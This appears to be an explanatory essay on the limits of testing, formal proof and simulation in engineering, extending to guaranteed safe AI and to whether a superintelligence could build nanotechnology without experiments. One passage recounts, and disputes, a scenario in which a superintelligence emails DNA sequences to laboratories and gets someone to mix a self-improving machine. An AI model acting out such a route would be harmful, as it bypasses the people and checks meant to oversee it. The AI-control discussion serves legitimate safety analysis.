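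Building from well-characterised parts uses tests that others have already done. Chip designers rely on circuit elements that the factory has measured, and Cross and Vesely estimated that a new rocket is less likely to fail if many of its parts have flown before. But a part's record covers only the conditions in which people have used it. The method also limits what a designer can invent, since a radically new part has no record.

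### How many successes does trust require?

Suppose a team believes its checker is now so good that it can stop testing each new design. The evidence is a series of builds, all of which worked. If the true failure rate is *q* and the builds are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

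(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than this, so many successes in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

Showing that at least 90% of designs work on the first attempt takes 29 builds without a failure. Showing that at least 99% do takes 299, or 473 if one fails. The three soft robots that Chen and colleagues built all worked, but three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, even if we ignore that the researchers picked promising designs.

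A system also needs a success rate well above 99% to have a good chance of demonstrating 99% in this test. One that succeeds exactly 99% of the time would get through 299 builds without a failure only about one time in 20, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time would do so about three times in four.

Building and testing 300 toy robots, at less than two hours each, would take a little over 500 hours. For brackets, 300 builds at one a week would take almost six years. For rockets, 300 builds are not feasible, because Slingshot counted only 40 first flights of new rockets worldwide over 15 years. Even if all 40 had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been 7%.

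*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars. It says that if a car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That "probably" is weak, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without one. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles.

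They add that such a conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers, for example, might behave more aggressively around self-driving cars once the cars are familiar. The problem is worse for designs, because a design system exists to produce new things. The 300 successes are evidence about the next design only if it comes from the same designer, checker and kind of task. Suppose one design in ten is now of a new kind, whose failure rate is unknown. The upper bound on the overall failure rate rises from 1% to almost 11%, since all the new ones might fail. A stronger AI model or a stricter specification can also change the rate, so the team would strictly have to start counting again.

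The builds must also be independent. Building one design 300 times shows that it is reliable, but gives almost no evidence about the system's next design. Suppose the 300 builds are variations on ten basic designs, and variations on the same design always succeed or fail together. The team then has only ten independent results, and the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

Measuring how far off each prediction was gives more information than recording a pass or a fail. If 20 circuit boards all pass, the rule gives an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. But if all their measurements are close to the simulated values, and the next board has a margin much larger than any of the errors, its chance of failure seems much lower than 14%. This inference also assumes that the next error will resemble the previous ones.

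Simulations can't substitute for builds in this calculation. A design that passes 300 randomly varied simulations probably fails in fewer than 1% of the conditions the simulator can produce. The simulations are useful and cost very little to run, but the chance that real conditions fall outside the simulated ones is unknown.

### What a proof can do for a chip

A mathematical proof can cover all of a design's behaviour, while tests and simulations only sample it. The adding and subtracting unit that Verkor's agent tested had 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to try, but a proof that a 32-bit adder works needs only eight cases and some algebra.

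An adder works as people do on paper, one position at a time from the right. At each position it adds two bits, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the position before. It produces a sum bit *s* and a carry *c′* for the next position. The circuit for one position is correct if

a + b + c = s + 2c′

Each of the three inputs is 0 or 1, so there are eight combinations, and a program can check them all. The position furthest to the right counts ones, the next counts twos, the next fours, and so on. Multiply each position's equation by its value and add all 32 equations together. Every carry between two positions now appears once on each side and cancels. If no carry enters at the start, this leaves

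A + B = S + 2³² × (final carry)

where *A* and *B* are the full numbers and *S* is the 32-bit result. The adder is therefore correct for every possible pair of inputs.

Engineers use programs to prove much more complicated statements about chips, and Architect Labs' AI system writes some proofs along with its circuits. A processor's specification might require that an instruction never stores a result if the program has jumped past it. An early version of VerCore broke this rule. Proving that a design follows the rule would exclude every such bug, including those that no test program triggers.

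Proofs are especially valuable for digital logic because a small change in input can change its behaviour abruptly. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares testing a computer with testing a car. An experienced driver can judge from a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill. A computer is more like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. Most mechanical parts are more like the ordinary car, so a bracket that holds 10 kg and 12 kg will almost certainly hold 11 kg.

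Paulson also describes what still needs testing in seL4, an operating system core whose functions all have proofs. Its developers test the assumptions behind the proofs, the configurations that the proofs don't cover, and how fast the code runs. They also test whether seL4 works with other software and does what they intended. Researchers who tested CompCert, a partly verified program for translating code, found bugs only in the unverified parts. Both examples are software, but chips are checked with a similar mix of proof and testing.

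A proof that an adder gives the right answers doesn't show that its signals will arrive before the next clock tick, or that the transistors will survive the heat. It also doesn't cover properties missing from the specification. The AI-designed processor that suddenly slowed down in round 238 of its benchmark could have passed a proof that every answer was correct. Proofs also don't prevent respins caused by the customer changing the specification.

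### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers on duty doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. A programmer begins with a *model*, a simplified picture of the world, and uses it to write both the specification and the program. A proof shows that the program meets the specification. If the model has no moon in it, the specification and program can both leave out the moon and still agree. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call what such proofs show "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

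Smith's argument has two parts, and the simpler one is that a specification can fail to express what people want. He imagines a program that has to find two numbers whose product is a given number. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification, but the programmer wanted 2 and 7. This kind of mistake is easy to correct once somebody notices it, but physical products have far more unstated requirements. A specification for a refrigerator might list its temperature, power use, cost and volume, but it would probably omit the requirement that the door not fling out projectiles when it opens.

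The other part is the link between the model and the world, where Smith pointed out that there was no theory of how well a model fits reality and that the usual mathematical methods don't address the question. Simulation has the same limit, because it works within a model. Smith still saw value in proofs, since writing one forces people to state their assumptions and often exposes mistakes. But he considered a proof "at best added insurance" to experience with the real system.

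### Fetzer and his critics

Smith concluded that a proof is not enough. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof about a running program is impossible, and that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". We can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, so our knowledge of it comes from experience and is never certain.

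Ten computer scientists replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), which called Fetzer's article ill-informed and dangerous. They mainly objected that he had attacked a claim nobody made, since researchers in the field knew that a proof can't guarantee what hardware will do. Fetzer answered that the computer scientist Tony Hoare had made such a claim when he wrote that deduction from a program's text could, in principle, reveal all the consequences of running it.

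In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute and quoted that passage. A reader later pointed out that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words don't settle the matter, because "environment" could mean the physical computer or a mathematical description of it.

Other replies addressed the argument itself. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) conceded that physical logic gates don't always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but thought the difference small enough to ignore. They argued that if this difference ruled out useful proofs, it would also rule out physical science. Dobson and Randell thought that the field had oversold its methods, but also that Fetzer had failed to distinguish the reasons why a program works from the evidence that it does.

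Barwise himself held that proofs about programs are applied mathematics and are as trustworthy as the model behind them. Models of computers are unusually good because people built computers to behave like them. But showing that a whole system does its job also requires modelling its surroundings and users, which is much harder. Many faults in finished programs come from situations that nobody anticipated.

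The two sides were closer than their language suggested. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter against him, later wrote in a column quoted by egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Smith had said almost exactly the same thing in 1985. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. It therefore has little force against ordinary engineering practice, but it counts against any plan to replace the first physical test with a proof.

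### Can anyone verify a model of nature?

Fetzer's critics could rely on good models of logic gates. Oreskes and colleagues considered models of things that nobody designed, such as the rock around a planned nuclear waste store, and argued that it is impossible to verify such a model, in the sense of showing that it is true.

Proof works in a *closed system*, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. Natural systems are open. Their properties are only partly known, models average over fine details, and even the measurements depend on assumptions. When a prediction fails, it is often unclear whether the theory or one of these assumptions is wrong. When it succeeds, another model might have predicted the same thing, so it is a logical mistake to conclude that the model is true. This is like concluding that it is raining because someone who stays home on rainy days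 is at home.

A match with past data also doesn't guarantee good predictions. An error too small to notice over ten years of records can become large over the thousands of years that waste stays dangerous, and conditions may change. Engineers face the same problem when they test a part for a month and sell it for 20 years of use.

Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions make a model more probable, especially if numerous and varied. Their argument rules out certainty, but a model can still be good enough for a purpose. Part of the dispute is about words. Rykiel (1996), writing about models in ecology, found that some authors thought validation essential, some thought it impossible, and others held that one can only show a model to be wrong. Engineers who follow NAFEMS avoid much of the difficulty by asking only how accurate a model is for its intended uses, but their answer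 applies only to the uses they have tested.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues revived the old argument in 2024 when they proposed *guaranteed safe AI*. They want powerful AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, and they think testing alone can't provide one. Their approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

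The proposal mainly concerns the behaviour of AI systems, but a bridge or drug design could go through the same process. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show the value of theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% with modern engineering. Better theory probably explains much of the improvement, though bridge builders also learned from the collapses.

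One obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* (epsilon) at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, a plan of 1,000 steps is guaranteed only a 37% chance of success. Raising that to 99.9% requires an error rate of about one in a million. The formula is sound, but a proof can't supply the error rate, *ε*. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate of one in a million by observation alone takes about three million independent steps without an error. A robot that acts 100 times a second completes that many in about eight hours, although steps so close together are far from independent. New designs arrive much more slowly,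 so observing three million of them would take far longer.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This inference is reasonable, but people might still be unable to inspect such a model or confirm its accuracy in advance. They concede that even a perfect model of physics would not answer some questions. Whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

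Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software developer who maintains a widely used testing tool, objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because developers would have to show that the world model matches the world instead of showing that the AI is safe. His example is a related proposal that DNA-making machines should prove their products safe for humans. Such a proof would require far more biology than anyone knows. Proving that a machine refuses every sequence missing from an approved list would need no model of the body, but people would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list.

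Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replied to its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One critic had pointed out that the proofs for the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars covered its software, not the landing. Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can include a bound, such as a temperature staying below 50 degrees, without predicting the temperature. If all the bounds are correct, so are the conclusions drawn from them. A guarantee can also be useful without being certain, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1%.

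Cautious models are a good answer to the complaint that models are imprecise, but their cautious statements still have to be shown to be true. For the MIT robots, it would have been sound to assume that a friction pin holds at least 4 newton-millimetres, but not that it holds at least 20. Both figures sound cautious next to the 24.5 that the first simulator assumed, and only a measurement could show that the second was false. Like other safety margins, cautious models require evidence about how wrong the predictions can be.

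Ammann also proposes a monitor in case the model is wrong. It compares the running system with the model's predictions and switches the system to a simpler, safer mode if they disagree. This could work well for a robot that can stop or a power station that can shut down. It is less useful for a rocket that has just launched, and it can't correct the masks of a faulty chip. In each case, the monitor can test the model only after somebody has built the artefact and switched it on.

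## Could a far more capable AI design new technology without experiments?

A far more capable AI could probably skip many of the experiments that people need, but not all of them. Most of the debate is about nanotechnology, where a designer would have to use parts that nobody has built or measured. There are good arguments that such an AI could learn more from existing data, choose designs that are easy to predict, and test them faster. These are reasons to expect fewer and quicker experiments, but they don't show that a complicated machine made of new parts would work on the first build without any experiments.

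### Three claims about experiments

In this debate, *nanotechnology* means machines about the size of large molecules, with every atom in a chosen place. Cells already contain machines of this size, such as kinesin, a protein that walks along fibres carrying cargo. The question is whether an AI could design stronger ones that build many other things, including copies of themselves. In an overview some years ago, the research funder Open Philanthropy found little consensus about whether such machines are feasible.

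In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, described how a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person, might build new technology. It works out which proteins would fold into the parts it needs, emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make such things to order, and gets somebody to mix the results. The mixture forms a crude machine that can take instructions, and this machine builds better ones. A commenter quotes this route under *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* (2023), a LessWrong forum post that disputes it. The route includes no tests and no plan for what to do if the first mixture does nothing.

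People on both sides often mix up three claims:

- *No experiments*: the AI uses only existing knowledge and calculation, and its first build works.
- *Fewer experiments*: the AI needs some new measurements, but far fewer than people would.
- *Faster experiments*: the AI needs new measurements but gets each one sooner, for example from an automated laboratory.

They lead to very different predictions of how long a new technology takes:

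total time = thinking time + number of rounds × time per round

Suppose a design would take people ten years of thinking and 30 rounds of tests, where each round takes two weeks and has to wait for the results of the previous one. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a thinking speed at least 10,000 times that of humans. At that speed the thinking takes about nine hours, but the tests still take 60 weeks. Halving the number or length of the rounds cuts this to 30 weeks, and the AI has a working design on the first day only if it needs no rounds.

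### How much a few pictures can tell

Yudkowsky's best-known argument that data contain more information than people extract is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that turns out to be a picture of another universe. The picture arrives at one bit per second over about seven weeks, and another comes every ten years. After three pictures, physicists have worked out most of the laws of motion in the other universe, and the later pictures hold few surprises. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using sensory data efficiently. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame.

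Information theory supports part of this. Singling out one of *N* equally likely explanations takes log₂ *N* bits, so 20 bits are enough for a million. Each picture in the story has 4,194,304 bits, so the number of bits is rarely the limit. But as Yudkowsky accepts, a bit helps only if its value depends on which explanation is true.

The apple fails this test because, over a fall of one metre, Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by less than the width of a proton, which no webcam can detect. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous physicist titotal objected that there is no reason to consider general relativity when simpler physics explains everything in the frames. Yudkowsky had claimed only that the AI would consider the theory, perhaps without favouring it. He may be right, but an engineer has to know which theory is true,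 or at least which is accurate enough.

The physicists in the story have the same difficulty. After ten years of work on the first picture, two main theories survive. One describes objects in five-dimensional space, and the other describes a kind of computer program running on a grid. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, rule out the leading versions of the program theory, which brilliant people could not do in ten years of thought. Later, before the humans build anything in the other universe, they read its inhabitants' physics papers and use the experimental results in them. The story is therefore a better argument for needing fewer experiments than for needing none.

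Existing data can still contain answers that nobody has looked for. In the earlier toy car example, videos of the car driving show only the difference between the motor's force and the friction. But if one video shows the car coasting with its motor off, a good enough reasoner would work out the friction from how quickly the car slows, and then the motor's force, without measuring either one separately. If every video showed the motor running, it would still need a separate measurement.

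### Thinking in place of testing

Yudkowsky has often made strong claims about what a superintelligence could do. *Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability?* (2023) reads a list he posted as implying that it could rearrange matter almost at will, starting from modest resources. His later work with Soares is more careful about experiments. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another supplement to their book, they accept that even extremely intelligent reasoners must sometimes wait for results, but argue that the wait would be much shorter than people expect.

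Their main historical example is general relativity. They say that the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until the eclipse of 1919, and that this delay held up no real progress because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The eight years are counted from 1911, when Einstein's unfinished theory predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. He corrected the prediction in 1915, before anyone had managed to measure the bending. This supports their case, since he used thought and old data to fix a mistake that an experiment would otherwise have had to reveal.

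However, gravity is an unusually favourable case because one compact theory covers planets, apples and starlight, so we can learn a lot about each by observing the others. The strength of a metal part depends on its composition, its heat treatment and the flaws left by manufacture, none of which can be learned from Mercury's orbit.

Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways to test faster. An AI could run many cheap, unreliable tests at once, or combine several tests and separate the results afterwards. It could order one bacterium that makes many drugs instead of ordering each drug from a laboratory. They point to the Human Genome Project, which finished its 15-year plan two years early because better equipment did most of the mapping in the last two years. This is good evidence that people can speed up experiments, though the project still took 13 years.

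Another of their suggestions is to skip the test and build a device that works whichever of the ten best guesses is true. This is reasonable for one unknown, but with three unknowns and ten guesses for each, the device has to work in 1,000 combinations, and it still fails if the truth is something nobody guessed. Their example is GPS satellites, which engineers equipped to keep time both with and without Einstein's correction. That avoided a test before launch, but somebody still had to do the experiment in orbit, comparing the satellites' clocks with those on the ground to know which setting was right.

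Some tests can't be hurried much. The writer Kevin Kelly coined the word *thinkism* for the belief that a lack of intelligence is the main thing holding back progress. He objected that experiments on living things take time however clever the experimenter is. The 52-week trial of the lung drug rentosertib can't finish any sooner. An AI might find a chemical in the blood that predicts the result after a week, but doctors could rely on it only after comparing its predictions with results in real patients. Once they had done that for one drug, later trials of similar drugs might be much shorter. Kelly's objection is therefore a strong argument that an AI would still need experiments, but a weaker argument that it couldn't speed them up.

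### Designs chosen because they are easy to predict

Engineers can avoid designs that are hard to predict, whereas scientists have to explain whatever nature contains. Eric Drexler, who wrote the main theoretical study of molecular machines, *Nanosystems* (1992), emphasises this difference in *Radical Abundance*. Comments on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* quote long passages from *Radical Abundance*.

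Drexler's example of a system that is hard to predict is a chain of collisions between pool balls, where each collision magnifies any error in the aim. If each collision multiplies the error by 20, an initial error of a billionth of a millimetre, much less than the width of an atom, grows to half a metre after nine collisions. Knowing the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only two collisions. Much greater intelligence would help little here, but a designer doesn't have to build a machine that works like this. Water in a pipe swirls unpredictably, but it comes out of the tap reliably because the pipe limits how far the swirls can go.

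Drexler also describes how engineers manage with incomplete knowledge. To find the strength of a particular grade of steel, they look it up or pull a sample in a machine until it breaks, rather than calculating it from the laws of physics. In Drexler's words, "they ask the physical world directly". The successful participant in the ball-and-ramp exercise did the same when he filmed the ball. Engineers then add a safety margin for flaws and for errors in the calculation. Such margins keep aircraft wings attached without requiring a perfect theory of how aluminium cracks.

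Theoretical designs for nanotechnology rely on the same approach. Drexler analysed computers made of tiny sliding rods because in 1992 they were easier to analyse than electronic ones. In 1998 Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a hollow sphere of diamond or a similar crystal. As Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, he calculated that the sphere could hold gas at 100,000 times atmospheric pressure but planned to fill it to only 1,000. With that hundredfold margin, the cell would not burst even if his estimate of its strength were badly wrong.

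That margin covers how the finished cell behaves, but not how to make it. No factory can produce a flawless crystal sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across, and extra strength doesn't make it easier. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a first idea for a very new, complex design is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere". They conclude that engineers need only one path that works, even if a thousand fail. This is a good argument that the technology is possible, but somebody has to find out which paths fail, and that takes experiments when calculation can't rule them out.

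Drexler's argument also depends on measurements. Engineers can design a bridge without testing a whole bridge because somebody has already tested the steel. His argument is therefore strongest for new combinations of known parts and materials.

### Parts that nobody has measured

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* starts from this weakness. Its author agrees that an experienced engineer's new circuit board has a good chance of working the first time, because its chips behave very predictably when used as specified. No such parts exist for machines built atom by atom, so a designer would have to make the parts, measure them, build prototypes and study how they failed. The author accepts that an AI could learn from much less data than people need, but it would still need some, and he or she expects the work to take years and require first-rate laboratories.

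Physicists already know the laws that govern atoms, so an AI could try to simulate the parts instead of measuring them, but the amount of computation makes this difficult. An exact description of *n* particles that can each be in two states takes up to 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and one of Drexler's gears has around 3,500 atoms.

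Chemists use approximations instead, which a commenter on the post defends as often accurate. The commenter argues that researchers can check a fast method against a slower, more accurate one, or against the large amount of published data on ordinary substances. A designer would then need the slower method only for the basic parts, just as chip engineers simulate a transistor in detail once and then use a simplified model of it in larger circuits. This is a strong reply, though chip engineers also correct their models with factory measurements of real transistors.

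Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the design. Suppose two atoms can react in a way the designer wants or in a way that ruins the part. Each reaction has to get over an energy barrier, and if they are otherwise alike, the lower barrier wins by a ratio of about

ratio = e^(ΔE / kT)

Here ΔE is the difference between the barriers and kT is the typical energy of heat motion, about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. (An electronvolt is a unit of energy suited to single atoms.) If the calculated difference is 0.05 electronvolts, the right reaction should be 7 times as fast as the wrong one. But the methods that need less computing are often wrong by 0.1 electronvolts, and an error that size could make the wrong reaction 7 times as fast as the right one. If the calculated difference is 1 electronvolt, the same error is harmless, because the right reaction is still more than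 a million billion times as fast.

An AI that looked for reactions with large differences could rely on rough calculations, as Yudkowsky's side expects. But a machine needs many reactions and movements, and every one that matters must have such a margin. Another commenter on the post argues that small uncertainties would add up until a first attempt was very unlikely to succeed. That is true if some steps have thin margins, and nobody knows whether a useful machine could be designed without such steps.

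An attempt to build with diamond shows what can go wrong between calculation and laboratory. In the early 2000s Freitas, Ralph Merkle and others started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to make objects by placing atoms mechanically. They designed a tool to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and release them. In their first simulations, a version with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, usually because the atoms came away with the tool. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time.

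Only an experiment could show which simulation was right, and the project never got far enough to run one. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham spent ten months on diamond and obtained a few blurred images of the surface. The atoms at the end of the microscope's tip kept getting out of place, and the group had to move the tip to a metal sample and back to restore them. The group then turned to silicon, which was much easier to work with, and used mechanical force to flip a switch on its surface.

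The project was small, so its failure is weak evidence about what is possible. It isn't clear evidence against prediction either, because Moriarty had warned in 2004, from years of similar experiments, that even the simplest step was close to impossible in practice. An AI that had learned everything such experimenters know might have started with silicon and saved the ten months. It would still have needed a test, because the simulations disagreed.

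### What protein folding proves

Yudkowsky replied in a comment on the 2023 post that the same reasoning would have concluded in 2008 that not even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, because many weak forces hold a folded protein in shape and the chain passes through unstable shapes on the way. People did tell him in 2008 that predicting protein folding was hopeless, although he had claimed only that an AI could pick special proteins that were easy to predict. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that was nowhere near superintelligent, predicted the shapes of most natural proteins it was tested on.

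One commenter replied that AlphaFold 2 hadn't fully solved the problem, since its predictions were uncertain for some regions and revealed little about how proteins fit together. This reply is weaker now, because later versions predict many such combinations.

A better answer is that AlphaFold learned from experiments. Laboratories had spent about half a century measuring protein structures, and the system trained on well over 100,000 of them. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* adds that evolution made the problem easier by removing chains that didn't fold properly. Natural proteins are therefore far more regular than random chains, and a program can learn the regularities. A related point in the 2023 post is that proteins consist of a few simple building blocks. Knowing a protein's shape also isn't enough to know everything the protein does.

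Yudkowsky's reply refutes the argument that something is unpredictable because it cannot be simulated exactly. Nobody can simulate a folding protein exactly, yet AlphaFold predicts the folded structure. Anyone who says that nanotechnology needs experiments has to give another reason.

AlphaFold relied on a large archive of protein measurements, and no such archive exists for machines made of diamond. But AlphaFold can predict the structures of proteins that nobody has measured, so its reliance on the archive doesn't show that every new design needs its own experiments. Most of the archive came from people who were studying particular proteins for other reasons, which supports Yudkowsky's view that existing data contain more information than people extract. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that AI can reduce the number of experiments needed per design in fields where people have already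 done many.

Yudkowsky's claim about special cases is harder to judge. A designer who can choose the easiest proteins has a simpler task than a program that must predict them all, so success on natural proteins makes his 2008 claim more plausible. Claude's protein designs are a partial test of the claim, and about half of its top-ranked designs bound their targets. If a machine needed ten new proteins, each with an independent 50% chance of working, all ten would work about once in a thousand tries. With a 95% chance for each, all ten would work about 60% of the time. Better design could therefore greatly improve the chance of success, but a machine that takes instructions would have to do much more than bind to targets.

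Several commenters also questioned whether the AI would need to be right in one attempt, since it could try many plans in parallel or design a mixture that tests variations on itself. The author replied that even 10,000 parallel attempts would fail because the necessary data don't exist. That is too confident as a general rule. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 1% if each had a one-in-a-million chance, and nearly 100% if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance. However, the attempts would share the AI's mistaken beliefs, so they would tend to fail together. Testing variations within a mixture is also a form of experiment, even if no person is involved. The commenter who defended the optimistic side at greatest length leaned towards thinking a superintelligence could design nanomachines without experiments, but wouldn't bet on it at even odds either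 way.

### Estimating one technology at a time

General arguments about intelligence may not get much further than this. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes more specific work. It notes that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It quotes one forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, who expects nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two of there being a vast population of superhuman AI agents.

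The proposal has three steps. First, the researcher picks a technology and defines it exactly, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies. Second, the researcher states assumptions about the AI, including how many copies of it run, how fast they think and what machinery they control. Third, the researcher estimates how long the work would take or what resources it would need.

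Investigating this question doesn't require understanding a superintelligence. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, then more capable AIs could too. If the expert-level AIs couldn't, a smarter AI might still find a way they missed, but the negative result would at least show what extra ability it would need.

Epoch AI defends such estimates with past successes, while admitting that it picked them to make the point. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could get one there. His equation is

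change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 km per second, including losses on the way up. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km per second, so the rocket has to start 8.5 times as heavy as it finishes. A gunpowder rocket with an exhaust speed of 1 km per second would have to start about 12,000 times as heavy as it finishes. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell, without launching anything, which fuels were worth trying.

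The equation didn't show how to build an engine that wouldn't explode, and new rockets still often fail on their first flight. Calculation can show that a technology is possible, and roughly what it requires, long before anyone can produce a design that works. *Nanosystems* is a calculation of this kind, but Yudkowsky's 2008 route needs a working design.

When Epoch AI made the proposal in July 2026, it could think of only one public estimate of this sort. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in size within weeks. At one doubling every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. But solar panels are a familiar technology, so this is mainly an estimate of how fast robots could build, and is weaker evidence of how fast an AI could discover something new.

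One could estimate how many rounds of experiments nanotechnology would need by first listing the unmeasured properties of the new parts, how accurately the design needs each one, and which could come from calculation or existing data. The next step would be to work out which of the remaining properties can be measured in parallel and which must wait for earlier results. The two sides have so far mostly argued about the number of rounds by analogy.

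## How much does the cost of checking slow the growth of AI capability?

Checking slows AI most in fields where the only way to tell whether a design works is to build it or try it on people. In six months of 2026, AI and people working with it solved about a third of the most-discussed open problems in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. Drug trials still take as long as before. Forecasters disagree about how much this limits AI overall, and much depends on whether what a model learns from tasks that are easy to check also helps it with tasks that are not.

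### The verifier's law

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Others are harder to check than to do. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

From such cases Wei, an AI researcher, derives a "verifier's law". The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify in this sense if it meets five conditions:

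- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- *Speed*: checking a solution takes seconds.
- *Scalability*: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- *Low noise*: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- *Continuous reward*: the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

The reason lies in how training works. Each verdict adjusts the model a little, so a fast and accurate checker allows many adjustments that mostly point the right way. Four fields meet the conditions to very different degrees:

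| Condition | Mathematics | Software | Chip design | Drug design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | yes | mostly | mostly, once the specification is fixed | partly, because doctors weigh benefits against side effects |
| Speed | seconds for most formal proofs | seconds to minutes for tests | seconds to hours in simulation, months in silicon | about two weeks for binding, years for patients |
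| Scalability | yes | yes | in simulation | for binding, but hardly for trials |
| Low noise | yes, if the problem is stated correctly | partly, because tests miss bugs | partly, because most first chips need a second version | poor for binding, good for large trials |
| Continuous reward | no | partly, for example speed | yes, for example power use | yes, for example binding strength |

Mathematics fails the last condition, a graded score, because a proof is either valid or not, yet AI has advanced fastest there. Wei notes that averaging many passes and fails gives a graded score, so this condition seems to matter least. Chip and drug designers have plenty of graded measurements, but their quick checks are unreliable and their reliable ones are slow.

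Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But, as he also says, researchers rarely adopt benchmarks that are hard to check, so the popular ones are unlikely to include many counterexamples. The word "solvable" also makes the law hard to refute, since anyone can say that an unsolved problem has no solution within reach. The law is more useful as a forecast of which fields will advance first.

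### A record year for mathematics

On that reading, results from 2026 strongly support it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is probably the most famous problem on any such list.

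The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that programs can check a proof long before people understand it. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of an argument. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof checkers had accepted all of it. People will need months to understand how the proof works.

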